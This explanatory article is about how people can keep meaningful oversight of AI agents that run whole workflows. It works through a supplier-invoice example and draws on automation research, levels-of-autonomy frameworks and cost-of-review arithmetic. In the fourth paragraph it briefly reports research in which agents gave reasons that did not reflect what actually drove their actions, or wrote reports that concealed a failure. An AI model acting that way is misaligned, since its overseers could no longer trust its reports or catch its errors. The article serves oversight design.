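# Keeping people engaged when AI agents carry out whole tasks

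## What changes when an agent does the whole task

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal and carries out many steps using tools, with little or no human input between steps. Most of the tools are ordinary, such as a mailbox, file system, web browser or payment system. Organisations increasingly give agents whole workflows, which are start-to-finish tasks that a person could otherwise do or approve one step at a time. The person who used to do the task often stays on as the overseer, responsible for noticing and correcting the agent's errors. Overseeing a task is a different job from doing it, and research on control rooms and cockpits gave reasons to expect trouble with oversight long before AI agents existed.

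Suppose a company receives 400 supplier invoices a day. A clerk used to open each one, match it to a purchase order and a delivery note, check the bank details and release the payment. Software may have helped with one step, such as reading the amount off a scanned page. If it misread a digit, the clerk found out a minute later, when the amount did not match the order. Now an agent does everything from arrival to payment. On 8 of the 400 invoices, it pays a duplicate, pays in full for a short delivery, or sends money to an account number that a fraudster supplied. Each of these errors costs $500 if nobody catches it.

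The clerk no longer sees the work at each stage. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) contrasts agents with older predictive systems, which gave the overseer a single output to judge, such as a risk score. An agent produces a stream of intermediate actions faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, and an early mistake carries through the later steps. If the agent picks the wrong purchase order at the start, everything after that can look consistent, because the amount and account code match that order and the payment record appears to be in order.

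The clerk also didn't make the choices that now need checking. Someone who matched the invoice by hand would remember that two orders were plausible and why they chose one. A reviewer has to reconstruct that reasoning or accept the agent's account of it, and Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what drove their actions, or wrote reports that concealed a failure. The clerk sees the work late, too, perhaps after the payment run or when a supplier phones to ask where the money is.

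When an agent does the whole task, the person overseeing it loses situation awareness, which is knowing what state the work is in, what that state means and what is likely to happen next. Overseers have to make a deliberate effort to build the awareness that people doing the task pick up as they work.

Designers describe the overseer's position as in, on or out of the loop, though researchers also have finer scales for dividing work between people and machines. With a human in the loop, the agent stops at some point and waits for a person to act. With a human on the loop, it carries on while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene before an action takes effect. These labels don't cover whether the person is paying attention or understands the work. A clerk who approves 400 payments without reading them is in the loop by this definition but has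 no situation awareness.

### How long agents work alone

Most delegated work was still short at the start of 2026. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping, and only about one stretch of work in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Heavier use has grown since then.

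In *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Inside OpenAI, the median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on the day measured in June. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, which is possible only by running several agents at once. The direction of these figures is more certain than their size, because an automated classifier estimated the task lengths, and OpenAI's staff have unlimited use of Codex and know it unusually well.

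*My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026), one developer's timed log, describes an extreme case in which agents built 11 features of a phone app in 14.6 hours. One agent acted as manager. For each feature, it started another agent, approved that agent's plan, had two AI reviewers check the change, and merged the result, with no step at which a person made a decision.

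An agent's running time is different from the "time horizon" published by the evaluation organisation METR, which measures task difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon as the length of task, in hours of human expert work, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, models had reached the limit of what METR could reliably measure with its existing tasks, and it called any figure above 16 hours unreliable.

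*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents METR's latest evaluations, which use much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving quickly but stayed weaker on tasks that call for judgement. Models also designed evaluations, but METR staff found none of them useful. Work inside companies also looks harder than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates of how long a task models can complete with 80% success, and found that estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

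Agents do long stretches of work well when a program can check the result, but they are weaker when a person has to judge it. This is awkward for an overseer, because a human checker adds least when a program can do the checking.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The invoice agent gets 98% of its invoices right, and much of the difficulty comes from that reliability. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks where automatic controllers had taken over the routine work and a human operator remained in case of trouble.

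The argument starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting them. These tasks amount to checking that the automatic system works and taking over when it does not.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and in few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects. After a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may have become a novice again. Knowledge also depends on practice, since people recall best what they use often, and they develop a working understanding of a process only by acting on it and seeing what happens. People usually have to take over when something has gone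 wrong, which demands more skill than the daily work did. Bainbridge added that the first people to monitor automated plants were former manual operators who relied on what they had learned in that work, and that their successors would not have this experience.

An operator responding to an alarm has to act on minimal information about the current state of the process, even if their skills are intact. Manual operators, by contrast, used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

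Monitoring is harder than it sounds. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. So an automatic alarm has to detect problems, and somebody must then notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the attention problem, because people can write down numbers without paying attention to them.

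A company installs a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it does the job properly. When the machine makes decisions faster and uses more factors than a person can follow, even an attentive operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called checking the machine in this way "an impossible task". Her closing irony is that the most successful systems, which almost never need a person, may need the largest investment in training that person.

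"Ironies of Automation" draws on other people's experiments and on observation of industrial plants, reports no measurements of its own, and concerns processes that keep moving while the operator thinks. Office work often allows more time. A company can hold a suspicious payment until morning, and Bainbridge remarked that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. But agents are less predictable than plant controllers, which followed fixed rules. An agent may reach the same goal by a different route tomorrow, so the overseer has less chance to learn what normal looks like. Bainbridge's reasoning about knowledge, current awareness and monitoring still applies to overseeing agents, though most of the reasoning about manual dexterity does not.

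A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that overseeing needs. They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise. This shows that the new job is harder, but not that people cannot learn it, and some of their evidence for decline comes from users' own reports. Their case is good enough to justify planning for a decline, but they don't estimate how fast it would happen.

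### Three failures that need different remedies

Bainbridge's argument conflates several ways an overseer can let an error through. It helps to separate them, because fixing one does not fix the others.

The clerk may not notice the agent's errors. Suppose 8 of the day's 400 invoices contain errors and the clerk opens 10 at random. On about four days in five, those 10 will contain no errors. Even a diligent clerk can be misled by these samples into thinking the agent is fine, while the company loses close to $4,000 a day. Before long the clerk opens five invoices a day, then two. This is complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, usually after it has worked well for a while.

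The clerk may also see the error and misjudge it. For example, an invoice shows a new bank account, the agent has noted that the supplier confirmed the change by email, and the clerk accepts this without asking whether the email was genuine. Automation bias includes both following a machine's wrong advice and missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, though the second overlaps with not noticing. The clerk can also make the opposite mistake and block a correct payment, leaving a supplier unpaid. Accepting a bad payment and blocking a correct one are both mistakes about when to override, that is, when to reject or change what the machine proposed or did, so overriding more often does not in itself make the clerk a better overseer.

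In the remaining case, the clerk can no longer do the work. Two years on, the clerk stops an odd-looking invoice but cannot remember how the company books partial deliveries or whom to ask in the warehouse. This is skill loss, a decline in what a person can do unaided, caused by lack of practice. A study of doctors who perform colonoscopies suggests that it can set in within months. A clerk who joined after the agent arrived is worse off, having never learned the skill. Mitchell and colleagues raise the same worry about people who learn a task when an agent is already doing it.

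Better alarms and shorter stints of checking may help a clerk who has stopped looking, but they do nothing for one who looks and believes the agent's note. That clerk needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as a call to the supplier on a number already on file. A clerk who has forgotten how to do the work needs practice. Companies that don't distinguish these problems send bored clerks on refresher courses, or add warnings to a screen that nobody can interpret. When an error gets through, it helps to find out whether the clerk opened the invoice, what they made of it, and whether they could have resolved it without the agent.

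The failures make one another worse. Someone who has not matched an invoice in a year has a poor sense of what an odd one looks like, so they are less likely to notice one.

### What it means to be engaged

Checking all 400 invoices at 3 minutes each takes 20 hours a day, or two and a half full-time people. At $40 an hour, that costs $800. Uncaught errors would cost $4,000, so full review pays for itself if it stops more than one error in five. But the company brought in the agent to save labour, and if clerks used to spend about three minutes on an invoice, full review cancels that saving.

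It may not deliver full review either. The checkers would encounter one error in every 50 invoices, or one every two and a half hours. Reading an invoice is more active than watching a dial, so the half-hour limit found in the laboratory does not apply directly, but the checkers would still go a long time between errors. The company can end up paying for 20 hours of checking in which people click through the invoices without really reviewing them.

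A useful definition of a meaningfully engaged overseer is therefore someone who can detect the agent's errors, understand them and correct them in time, meaning before the money leaves or while the company can still get it back. Being at the desk doesn't establish this, and neither does clicking "approve", which looks the same in the log whether or not anyone read the invoice. Anthropic takes a similar view, that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, without approving every action. It treats the more frequent interruptions by experienced users as a sign of active monitoring. They probably are, but they don't show whether the users stopped the right thing.

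The catch rate, the share of the agent's errors that the overseer detects, is the deciding measure of oversight. For example, one clerk might click through all 400 invoices and stop 2 of the 8 errors, while another reads 40 well-chosen ones in two hours and stops 6. The second clerk has saved the company $3,000 for $80 of work, even though the first clerk's log looks more impressive.

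## Describing who does what

Before choosing which invoices the clerk should read, a designer has to know which decisions the agent makes alone, which it leaves to the clerk, and how much of the rest the clerk can see. The phrase "in the loop" is too coarse to describe this. Researchers have been building finer scales since the 1970s, but these describe one step better than a whole workflow.

### Levels and stages

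The best-known scale comes from undersea engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers could share the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. They set out ten levels of automation, running from the person doing everything to the machine doing everything. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens reworded the list in 2000, roughly as follows:

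1. The person decides and acts without help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
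10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

An invoice agent is at level 6 if it queues a payment and sends it at 4 p.m. unless the clerk cancels. It is at level 7 if it sends the payment immediately and then emails the clerk.

The list puts several different quantities on a single scale. Levels 2 to 4 concern how far the computer narrows the choice, levels 5 and 6 concern permission, and levels 7 to 9 concern what the person learns afterwards. These can vary separately. For example, an agent can wait for approval, as at level 5, without showing the clerk how it arrived at its proposal.

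The list also concentrates on choosing and acting, which come after the facts have been gathered and interpreted. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, so a system is described by a profile of four levels. An agent with the profile high, high, low, high might read invoices and find the matching orders unaided, leave the decision to pay to the clerk, and then make the payment itself.

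Researchers often reduce the profile to a degree of automation, which is higher when automation reaches later stages of a task or a higher level within a stage. The ranking is clear when one arrangement is at least as automated as another at every stage. It is much less clear when each is more automated at a different stage. For example, an agent might read invoices unaided but wait for approval before paying, while older software needs a clerk to type in the details but then pays automatically.

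Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided tasks into four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. A person, a computer or both together can perform each function, and ten named combinations make up the levels of automation. Designers had usually given each task either to the human or to the machine, and the two researchers wanted intermediate arrangements that would keep the operator involved.

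With agents, it is useful to distinguish who generates the options from who chooses among them. Suppose an invoice is for more than the order, and the agent offers the clerk two explanations, a price rise or a partial delivery. In what Endsley and Kaber call "decision support", the clerk can add a third explanation, such as fraud. In their "rigid system", the clerk can only pick from the agent's list. The clerk makes the final choice in both cases, but in the rigid system the right explanation may not be among the options.

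### Roles for people who use agents

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, built a scale for AI agents around the role of the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and they treat it as a choice separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it has to consult its user before each action. Their five roles, from least to most autonomy, come with different controls:

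| User's role | How the work is divided | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and drives the work; the agent helps on request | Control the whole workflow; the agent acts only when the user calls on it or accepts its suggestion |
| Collaborator | Both plan and carry out parts of the task | Edit the plan and the agent's output, reassign parts, take over at any time |
| Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks for advice and preferences | Comment, request changes, pause the agent, have it redo steps; perhaps no way to edit or take over directly |
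| Approver | The agent works alone until it is stuck or reaches a consequential action | Specify in advance which actions need approval, supply passwords, accept or reject |
| Observer | The agent makes every decision | Read the activity log, use an emergency off-switch |

If the agent has matched an invoice to the wrong order, a clerk in the collaborator role can correct the match, while a clerk in the consultant role can tell the agent to correct it. A clerk in the approver role can reject the payment, but then depends on the agent to propose something better. The role names can be confusing, because Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's browser agent, called Operator, at the collaborator level.

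The scheme has no level between approver and observer for an agent that never asks for anything but can be paused at any moment. A clerk supervising an invoice agent of this kind has more control than an observer and is asked for less than an approver. Plenty of real supervision works this way. A "user" in this framework may also be an AI agent. In Blahunka's app-building log, the manager agent that approved the other agents' plans would count as their user, so anyone who writes "user approves" should also state whether the user is a person.

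Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to act on an intention and depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day unsupervised. The invoice company may protect more money by removing the agent's access to the bank, so that it can prepare payments but not send them, than by giving the clerk a different role.

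*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that developers obtain an autonomy certificate, a digital document stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. An outside body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. The paper's published version suggests that government institutes, nonprofits such as METR, or companies could fill this role. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it.

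The test they sketch for assigning a level suits this purpose poorly. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is below a chosen threshold, a standby user adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent passes. The level reflects the least help the agent needed to pass. With a threshold of 95%, the invoice agent passes alone because it gets 98% of invoices right. It then counts as fully autonomous, even if the company built it to stop before every payment. With a threshold of 99%, it fails alone and passes with an approver only if that person catches at least 4 of the 8 errors. So the level depends on the threshold and the standby user's skill. It also measures how much help the agent needs, whereas the certificate is about how much freedom it has.

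### The invoice workflow, step by step

Suppose the company has the clerk approve the day's payments in one batch before the payment run, and describes the whole arrangement as level 5, "the person approves". Broken into steps, it looks different:

| Step | Stage | What happens | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Acquiring information | The agent extracts the supplier, amount and bank details; the clerk can open the scan | 8 |
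| Match to order | Analysing information | The agent picks an order and a delivery note and shows the clerk their numbers | 7 |
| Resolve mismatch | Selecting an action | The agent decides what explains a difference and writes its reason in a log that the clerk can open | 8 |
| Approve | Selecting an action | The agent proposes a payment; the clerk accepts or rejects it | 5 |
| Pay | Carrying out the action | The agent sends the approved payment and confirms it to the clerk | 7 |

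Some of these entries are debatable, because resolving a mismatch involves analysis as well as a decision, and the ten levels fit reading and matching only loosely. The table still shows where the problem is.

The agent should catch all three kinds of costly error when it resolves mismatches. A duplicate invoice refers to an order the company has already paid for, a short delivery doesn't match the delivery note, and a fraudster's account number differs from the one on file. If one of these errors reaches the clerk, the agent has already missed the difference or dismissed it, and the amount and the order on the clerk's screen agree. "Level 5" correctly describes the approval button, but the clerk has no part in the earlier decision that causes the loss.

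The mean of the five levels is 7, but it is meaningless because the levels only give an order and the gaps between them are not equal. It would be more useful to lower the level at the mismatch step to 4, where the agent suggests an explanation and the clerk decides, and to let invoices with no mismatch go through at level 7. The clerk would see fewer invoices, each with the doubtful fact shown. Any mismatch the agent failed to notice would still go through.

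### What the scales leave out

Even a step-by-step profile omits much of what an overseer of a whole workflow needs to know. For example, the level is the same whether the clerk approves each payment as it comes up or all 400 at the end of the day. The agent handles 50 invoices an hour over an eight-hour day, so after four hours without contact it has processed 200 and made about 4 costly errors.

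The same level can also cover actions with very different consequences. An agent at level 7 might post an entry in the company's ledger or send a bank transfer, and in both cases it would tell the clerk afterwards. The clerk can still reverse the ledger entry a week later, but may be unable to recover the transfer after an hour.

Results also differ in how hard they are to check. A clerk can compare an amount with an order in seconds, but finding out whether a supplier really changed banks takes a phone call, which may go unanswered. An approval button gives the clerk equal authority over both results but far less real control over the bank change. Shneiderman (2020) addresses a related weakness by rating automation and human control separately, and aims to make both high. For instance, the invoice company could automate all the reading and matching but still hold every payment to a new account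 until someone has called the supplier.

Who knows what also matters. The clerk can stop a payment, but the warehouse staff know whether 80 boxes arrived or 100, so a longer veto period helps little if nobody asks them. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning describe similar questions from their work on highly automated nuclear plants. They asked whether operators should deal with many separate automatic agents or with one that represents them all, and whether one crew member should handle the exchange with the automation or the whole crew should share it. They found no useful guidance on either question in the research on levels of automation.

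### The dispute over whether levels help

Jamieson and Skraaning were replying to David Kaber, co-author of the 1999 taxonomy, in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. Kaber's opening article noted criticisms that designers should not use some levels of automation at all, that levels do not identify who is responsible for outcomes, and that they address the wrong design question, according to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Kaber's remedy, as later summarised in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019), was to add to each level a description of how people respond to it, both in normal operation and when something goes wrong.

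Jamieson and Skraaning wanted researchers to consider dropping levels altogether. Much of their argument concerns whether levels predict human performance, which is a question for experiments, but they also had evidence that levels fail as descriptions. Several airlines had adopted rigid definitions of levels for the flight deck and later abandoned them. Pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, and the resulting combinations don't fall into a single order from low to high. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker from the oilfield company Schlumberger asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes. The drilling group had by then been reviewing the idea for five or six meetings.

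Their most direct evidence comes from a nuclear simulator. Their slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe a 1998 experiment in which two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six realistic scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to verify those classifications by counting how many controllers, protections and automatic programs were active in each scenario, for how long, and how often operators did the work by hand instead. They combined these figures in many ways, but no result matched the experts' classification, and almost any level could be justified for a given scenario.

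Jamieson and Skraaning report that Kaber defended levels of automation as handy and said designers should not discard them without a replacement. Kaber also pointed to the car industry, where the standards body SAE had adopted levels of driving automation. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the SAE scheme leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both affect how a car moves. They also rejected the idea that critics must offer an alternative before anyone gives up a concept that doesn't work.

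In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the stages and levels he had helped devise. He argued that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. Sheridan, who began this line of work, was less hopeful and wrote that a science of dividing functions between people and automation "may be an unachievable objective".

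The critics have the stronger argument about whole systems. In the nuclear scenarios, many automatic devices start and stop while people work around them, and one number cannot summarise that. But at some steps in an office workflow, a software setting determines whether the agent waits for a person, so the level at those steps is a matter of fact. The airlines similarly gave up the ladder but kept describing individual features. The drilling workshop is weaker evidence because it reports one group's response to one question, though the participants had tried to use the idea.

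By 2019, Kaber recommended using the original levels in the concept phase of a project, to list feasible ways of dividing the work, and other methods for detailed design and testing. *Designing by Degree*, a conference paper, also gives levels a limited role, as part of a shared language for designers, used together with patterns for how people and machines work as a team. A limited role seems about right for AI agents too. A level can record what the software permits at one step, but a designer should not expect it to predict how well the clerk will catch errors.

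### A one-page description

A designer can fill in the page below once for each step that could cause a loss. The entries should record what the software allows, even if the agent usually does less. The right-hand column describes the mismatch step before any redesign. The person who can stop a bad payment has neither of the facts needed to recognise one, a weakness that the label "level 5" did not show.

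| Entry | What to write | Example: resolving a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow and overseer | The goal, and the overseer's name or job | Pay valid supplier invoices; accounts clerk |
| Agent | Model, instructions and tools; review the page when any of these changes | Current model; mailbox, order records and bank access |
| Step and stage | One decision or action, and which of the four stages it belongs to | Decide what explains a difference; selecting an action |
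| Level | The level from 1 to 10 that the software enforces | 8: the agent decides, and the clerk can look up the reason |
| Controls | What the person can see, edit, pause, reject or stop | Open the log; reject the payment later |
| Longest gap between contacts | Time, and number of cases handled in that time | One working day; 400 invoices |
| Undoing | How late someone can reverse the action, and what it costs after that | Free until the payment run; $500 per error afterwards |
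| Checking | Evidence that does not come from the agent, and the time it takes | Delivery note, or a call to the supplier's number on file; 3 minutes or more |
| Who has the information | The people who know whether the decision is right | Warehouse for deliveries; supplier for bank details |
| Who can stop it | A named person, and how that person gets the information in time | Clerk; no arrangement yet for asking the warehouse or the supplier |

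## Deciding how much of the task to hand over

Handing over more of a task usually improves everyday results, but it may leave the person less able to cope when something goes wrong. Psychologists have measured both effects, mostly in laboratories, and they disagree about whether this loss of ability also appears in professional work. A company has to weigh that risk against what a human check costs and saves, which it can calculate with simple arithmetic.

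### Better routine results, weaker recovery

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because higher trees fall harder. (DOA stands for degree of automation.) Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them published with another researcher. It pools results from 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation on the same task.

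The experiments measured performance in different units, such as seconds taken to find a fault or the share of correct decisions, so the researchers ranked the arrangements within each experiment. They ranked them first by degree of automation, with manual work lowest, and then by result. They gave results tied ranks where the difference was not statistically significant.

Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree. To calculate it, you count the pairs of arrangements in which the more automated one has the higher result, subtract the pairs in which it has the lower result, and divide by the total number of pairs. With three arrangements and one pair out of order, tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. Tau is +1 if the two rankings match completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Ties require a small correction. Tau measures how consistent a pattern is, not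 how large it is, so automation that saves a second and automation that saves an hour can both have a tau of +1.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, while the automation works | 16 | +.509 |
| Performance after a return to manual work | 9 | −.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.242 |

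The routine benefit is the most secure of these findings. The evidence for a loss of situation awareness is more mixed. Awareness fell as automation increased in five experiments, showed no relation to it in four, and rose in two. The average loss was barely statistically significant, and the fall in workload was not significant.

The researchers then looked at six experiments that compared automation that only gathers and analyses information with automation that also selects the action or helps select it. In these comparisons, the average tau rose to +.68 for routine performance and fell to −.90 for performance after a return to manual work. The researchers attribute the drop to people no longer choosing actions themselves, because choosing makes people work out what is going on, and they remember what they produced better than what they were given.

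The explanation is plausible, but little evidence supports the −.90. Judging by the values for individual experiments, only two of the six measured a return to manual work, and the same three researchers ran both. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. The meta-analysis does undermine the popular rule that a medium degree of automation is best. Each increase in automation seemed to bring some benefit and some added risk, with no safe point in the middle.

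### The Halden simulator study

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) tested the prediction on licensed professional crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a nuclear plant's whole control room. The crews followed realistic procedures to test the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with a computerised procedure system set to one of three degrees of automation. At some point a valve failed to close.

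Crews handled the failure no worse with more automation, and their workload did not change as expected. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, although it had been predicted to fall. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect was of little use to designers of complex systems.

In their 2020 reply, Wickens and colleagues mainly object that the study tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed, while the procedure system kept working correctly. The lumberjack effect concerns an aid that stops or gives wrong advice. A working aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, and more automation might help more. The study also didn't measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and handling failures. With eight crews in each condition, it could easily have missed a real difference.

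They also dispute the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews' ratings of how far "out of the loop" they felt did match the prediction, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave those ratings little weight. In *The Harder They Fall*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) answered each criticism and kept their conclusion.

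The objection about the valve is hard to answer. The Halden study is good evidence that a reliable aid need not weaken a professional crew's response to trouble in the plant, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the aid itself is wrong. The meta-analysis covers failing automation, but the studies in it rarely tested professionals. Halden researchers have since begun to address this gap with small simulator experiments on automation failure, using single operators instead of crews, according to slides published by SINTEF (2024), a Norwegian research institute.

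### Turbine operators and rail signallers

Interviews with people who use such systems for a living fit the lumberjack effect better than the Halden results do. Andersson (2010), in *A Conceptual Model for Analysis of Automation Usability Problems in Control Room*, observed nuclear turbine operators during simulator training and interviewed seven of them. The operators could start a turbine in three modes. In manual mode they operated each pump and valve themselves, following written procedures. In automatic mode a program ran the whole startup. In step mode the program ran one sequence at a time and waited for the operator to start the next.

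The operators preferred step mode. Fully automatic sequences ran too fast to follow, and one operator warned that they can "run away from you". Manual work gave operators a stronger feeling of control, but it was slower, made slips more likely and could narrow their attention to the task in hand. Step mode gave them the machine's speed and accuracy, and time between sequences to check the result on the wall panels and read ahead in the procedure.

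A fault removed that choice, because the operators had to abandon the automatic system until they found the cause. They went straight from supervising sequences to controlling individual parts. The more the program had been doing, the harder it was to find the cause. The interviews covered what seven people preferred and found difficult, but Andersson did not compare how well they performed in each mode. Poor displays also caused some of the trouble. For example, a warning lamp could blink briefly without leaving an entry in the event log.

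Results from rail signalling are more favourable to automation. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, tested six experienced signallers from a London signal box in the simulator used for their training. Each worked for half an hour at each of three levels of automation: setting every route by hand, using fixed automatic routes, and using a system that set routes from the timetable and resolved conflicts between trains. Halfway through each session, the researchers closed a busy station platform.

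Average performance against the timetable was 75% by hand, 82% with fixed routes and 85% with the full system. The difference between the two automated levels was not statistically significant. Workload was lowest with the full system, even during the disruption, but the disruption also raised it most there, from 1.8 to 3.7 on a nine-point scale. Signallers who had been sitting back had to start routing trains themselves. They also placed electronic reminders, a safety device that blocks routes from being set at a signal, to keep the automatic system from sending trains the wrong way.

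The automation kept running after the platform closed, and Balfe and colleagues did not measure situation awareness or score the disrupted period separately. Their results therefore support automating routine work and show that a disturbance can demand sudden effort, but they cannot show whether signallers recover less well from automation that fails. The reminders are still worth copying because they let signallers restrain the system in one place while it carried on everywhere else, whereas the turbine operators had to give up the whole program.

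### What carries over to agents

An agent that takes an invoice from arrival to payment covers all four stages, from acquiring information to carrying out the action. This is well past the boundary identified in the meta-analysis, so there is reason to expect that the agent will handle routine invoices well and that the clerk will struggle if they have to take over.

However, the experiments measured recovery after the automation broke down completely and people took the task back, whereas the clerk's main problem is finding errors while the agent carries on. An invoice agent that stops working is easy to notice, but its expensive errors look like finished work. The findings on situation awareness are less consistent than those on recovery, but they are closer to the clerk's problem because the researchers counted missed problems and wrongly followed advice as signs of lost awareness.

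The disagreement over Halden suggests a distinction that is useful in offices too, between trouble in the outside world and errors by the aid itself. If a supplier starts sending short deliveries and the agent flags each one correctly, the aid is working, and more automation may well help the clerk. But the agent might instead explain the shortages away and pay in full. The professional crews at Halden never faced an aid that was wrong in this way.

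Given the uncertainty, it makes sense to automate reading and matching freely but to be more careful about letting the agent decide what a mismatch means. In the previous section's redesign, the agent suggests an explanation and the clerk decides. Even a suggestion crosses the boundary, because it helps select the action. The company could instead show the clerk the order, the delivery note and the difference between them, and let the clerk work out the explanation. Each mismatch would take longer, but the clerk would still do the part of the work that seems to keep people aware of what is happening.

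Offices can also adopt step mode with little downside, since an invoice can usually wait a few hours. The agent can finish all the day's matching, then wait for the clerk to look at the results before preparing payments.

### When full review stops paying

Whatever checking does for the clerk's awareness, it has to justify its cost. Checking one invoice takes 3 minutes at $40 an hour, or $2. The check saves $500 if the invoice contains an error and the clerk catches it. On average, then, a check is worth the agent's error rate times the catch rate times $500, and it pays when that product is more than $2:

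error rate × catch rate × $500 > $2

With no review, the agent's 8 daily errors cost $4,000. If clerks check everything and catch 75% of the errors, the company spends $800 on labour and loses $1,000 to the two errors they miss, for a total of $1,800. Review costs more than it saves when the agent's error rate is below $2 / (0.75 × $500), or about 0.53%, which is roughly two errors a day. If the clerks catch only 25% of the errors, this threshold is 1.6%.

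| Agent's error rate | Errors a day | Daily cost, no review | Full review, 75% caught | Full review, 25% caught | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | $4,000 | $1,800 | $3,800 | 20% |
| 1% | 4 | $2,000 | $1,300 | $2,300 | 40% |
| 0.5% | 2 | $1,000 | $1,050 | $1,550 | 80% |
| 0.25% | 1 | $500 | $925 | $1,175 | Impossible |

As the agent improves, people must catch a larger share of its errors to justify full review, but they tend to catch a smaller share because errors become rarer. If the agent's error rate halves to 1% and the clerks' catch rate falls from 75% to 25%, review goes from saving $2,200 a day to losing $300 a day. The clerks are as busy as before, so the company would notice only if it measured both the error rate and the catch rate. Below an error rate of 0.4%, full review costs more than the errors would, even if the clerks caught every one.

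The formula leaves out the harm that checking can do. If clerks block four correct payments a day and each takes $25 of someone's time to sort out, this adds $100 a day to the cost of checking and raises the threshold at a 75% catch rate from 0.53% to 0.6%. The formula also leaves out some benefits of checking, such as keeping the clerks in practice.

The average also hides differences between invoices. At a 75% catch rate, checking an invoice with new bank details is worth $37.50 if 10% of such invoices are wrong. Checking an exact match from a long-standing supplier is worth 38 cents if 0.1% of those are wrong. Even if reviewing every invoice isn't worthwhile, reviewing some kinds may still be, so the company should do the calculation separately for each kind it can tell apart in advance.

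### Four more tests for each step

The calculation uses an average loss and takes the cost of a check as given. Before handing over a step, a company should also consider whether it can undo the result, how easily someone can check it, how bad the worst case is, and whether anyone could do the work if the agent stopped.
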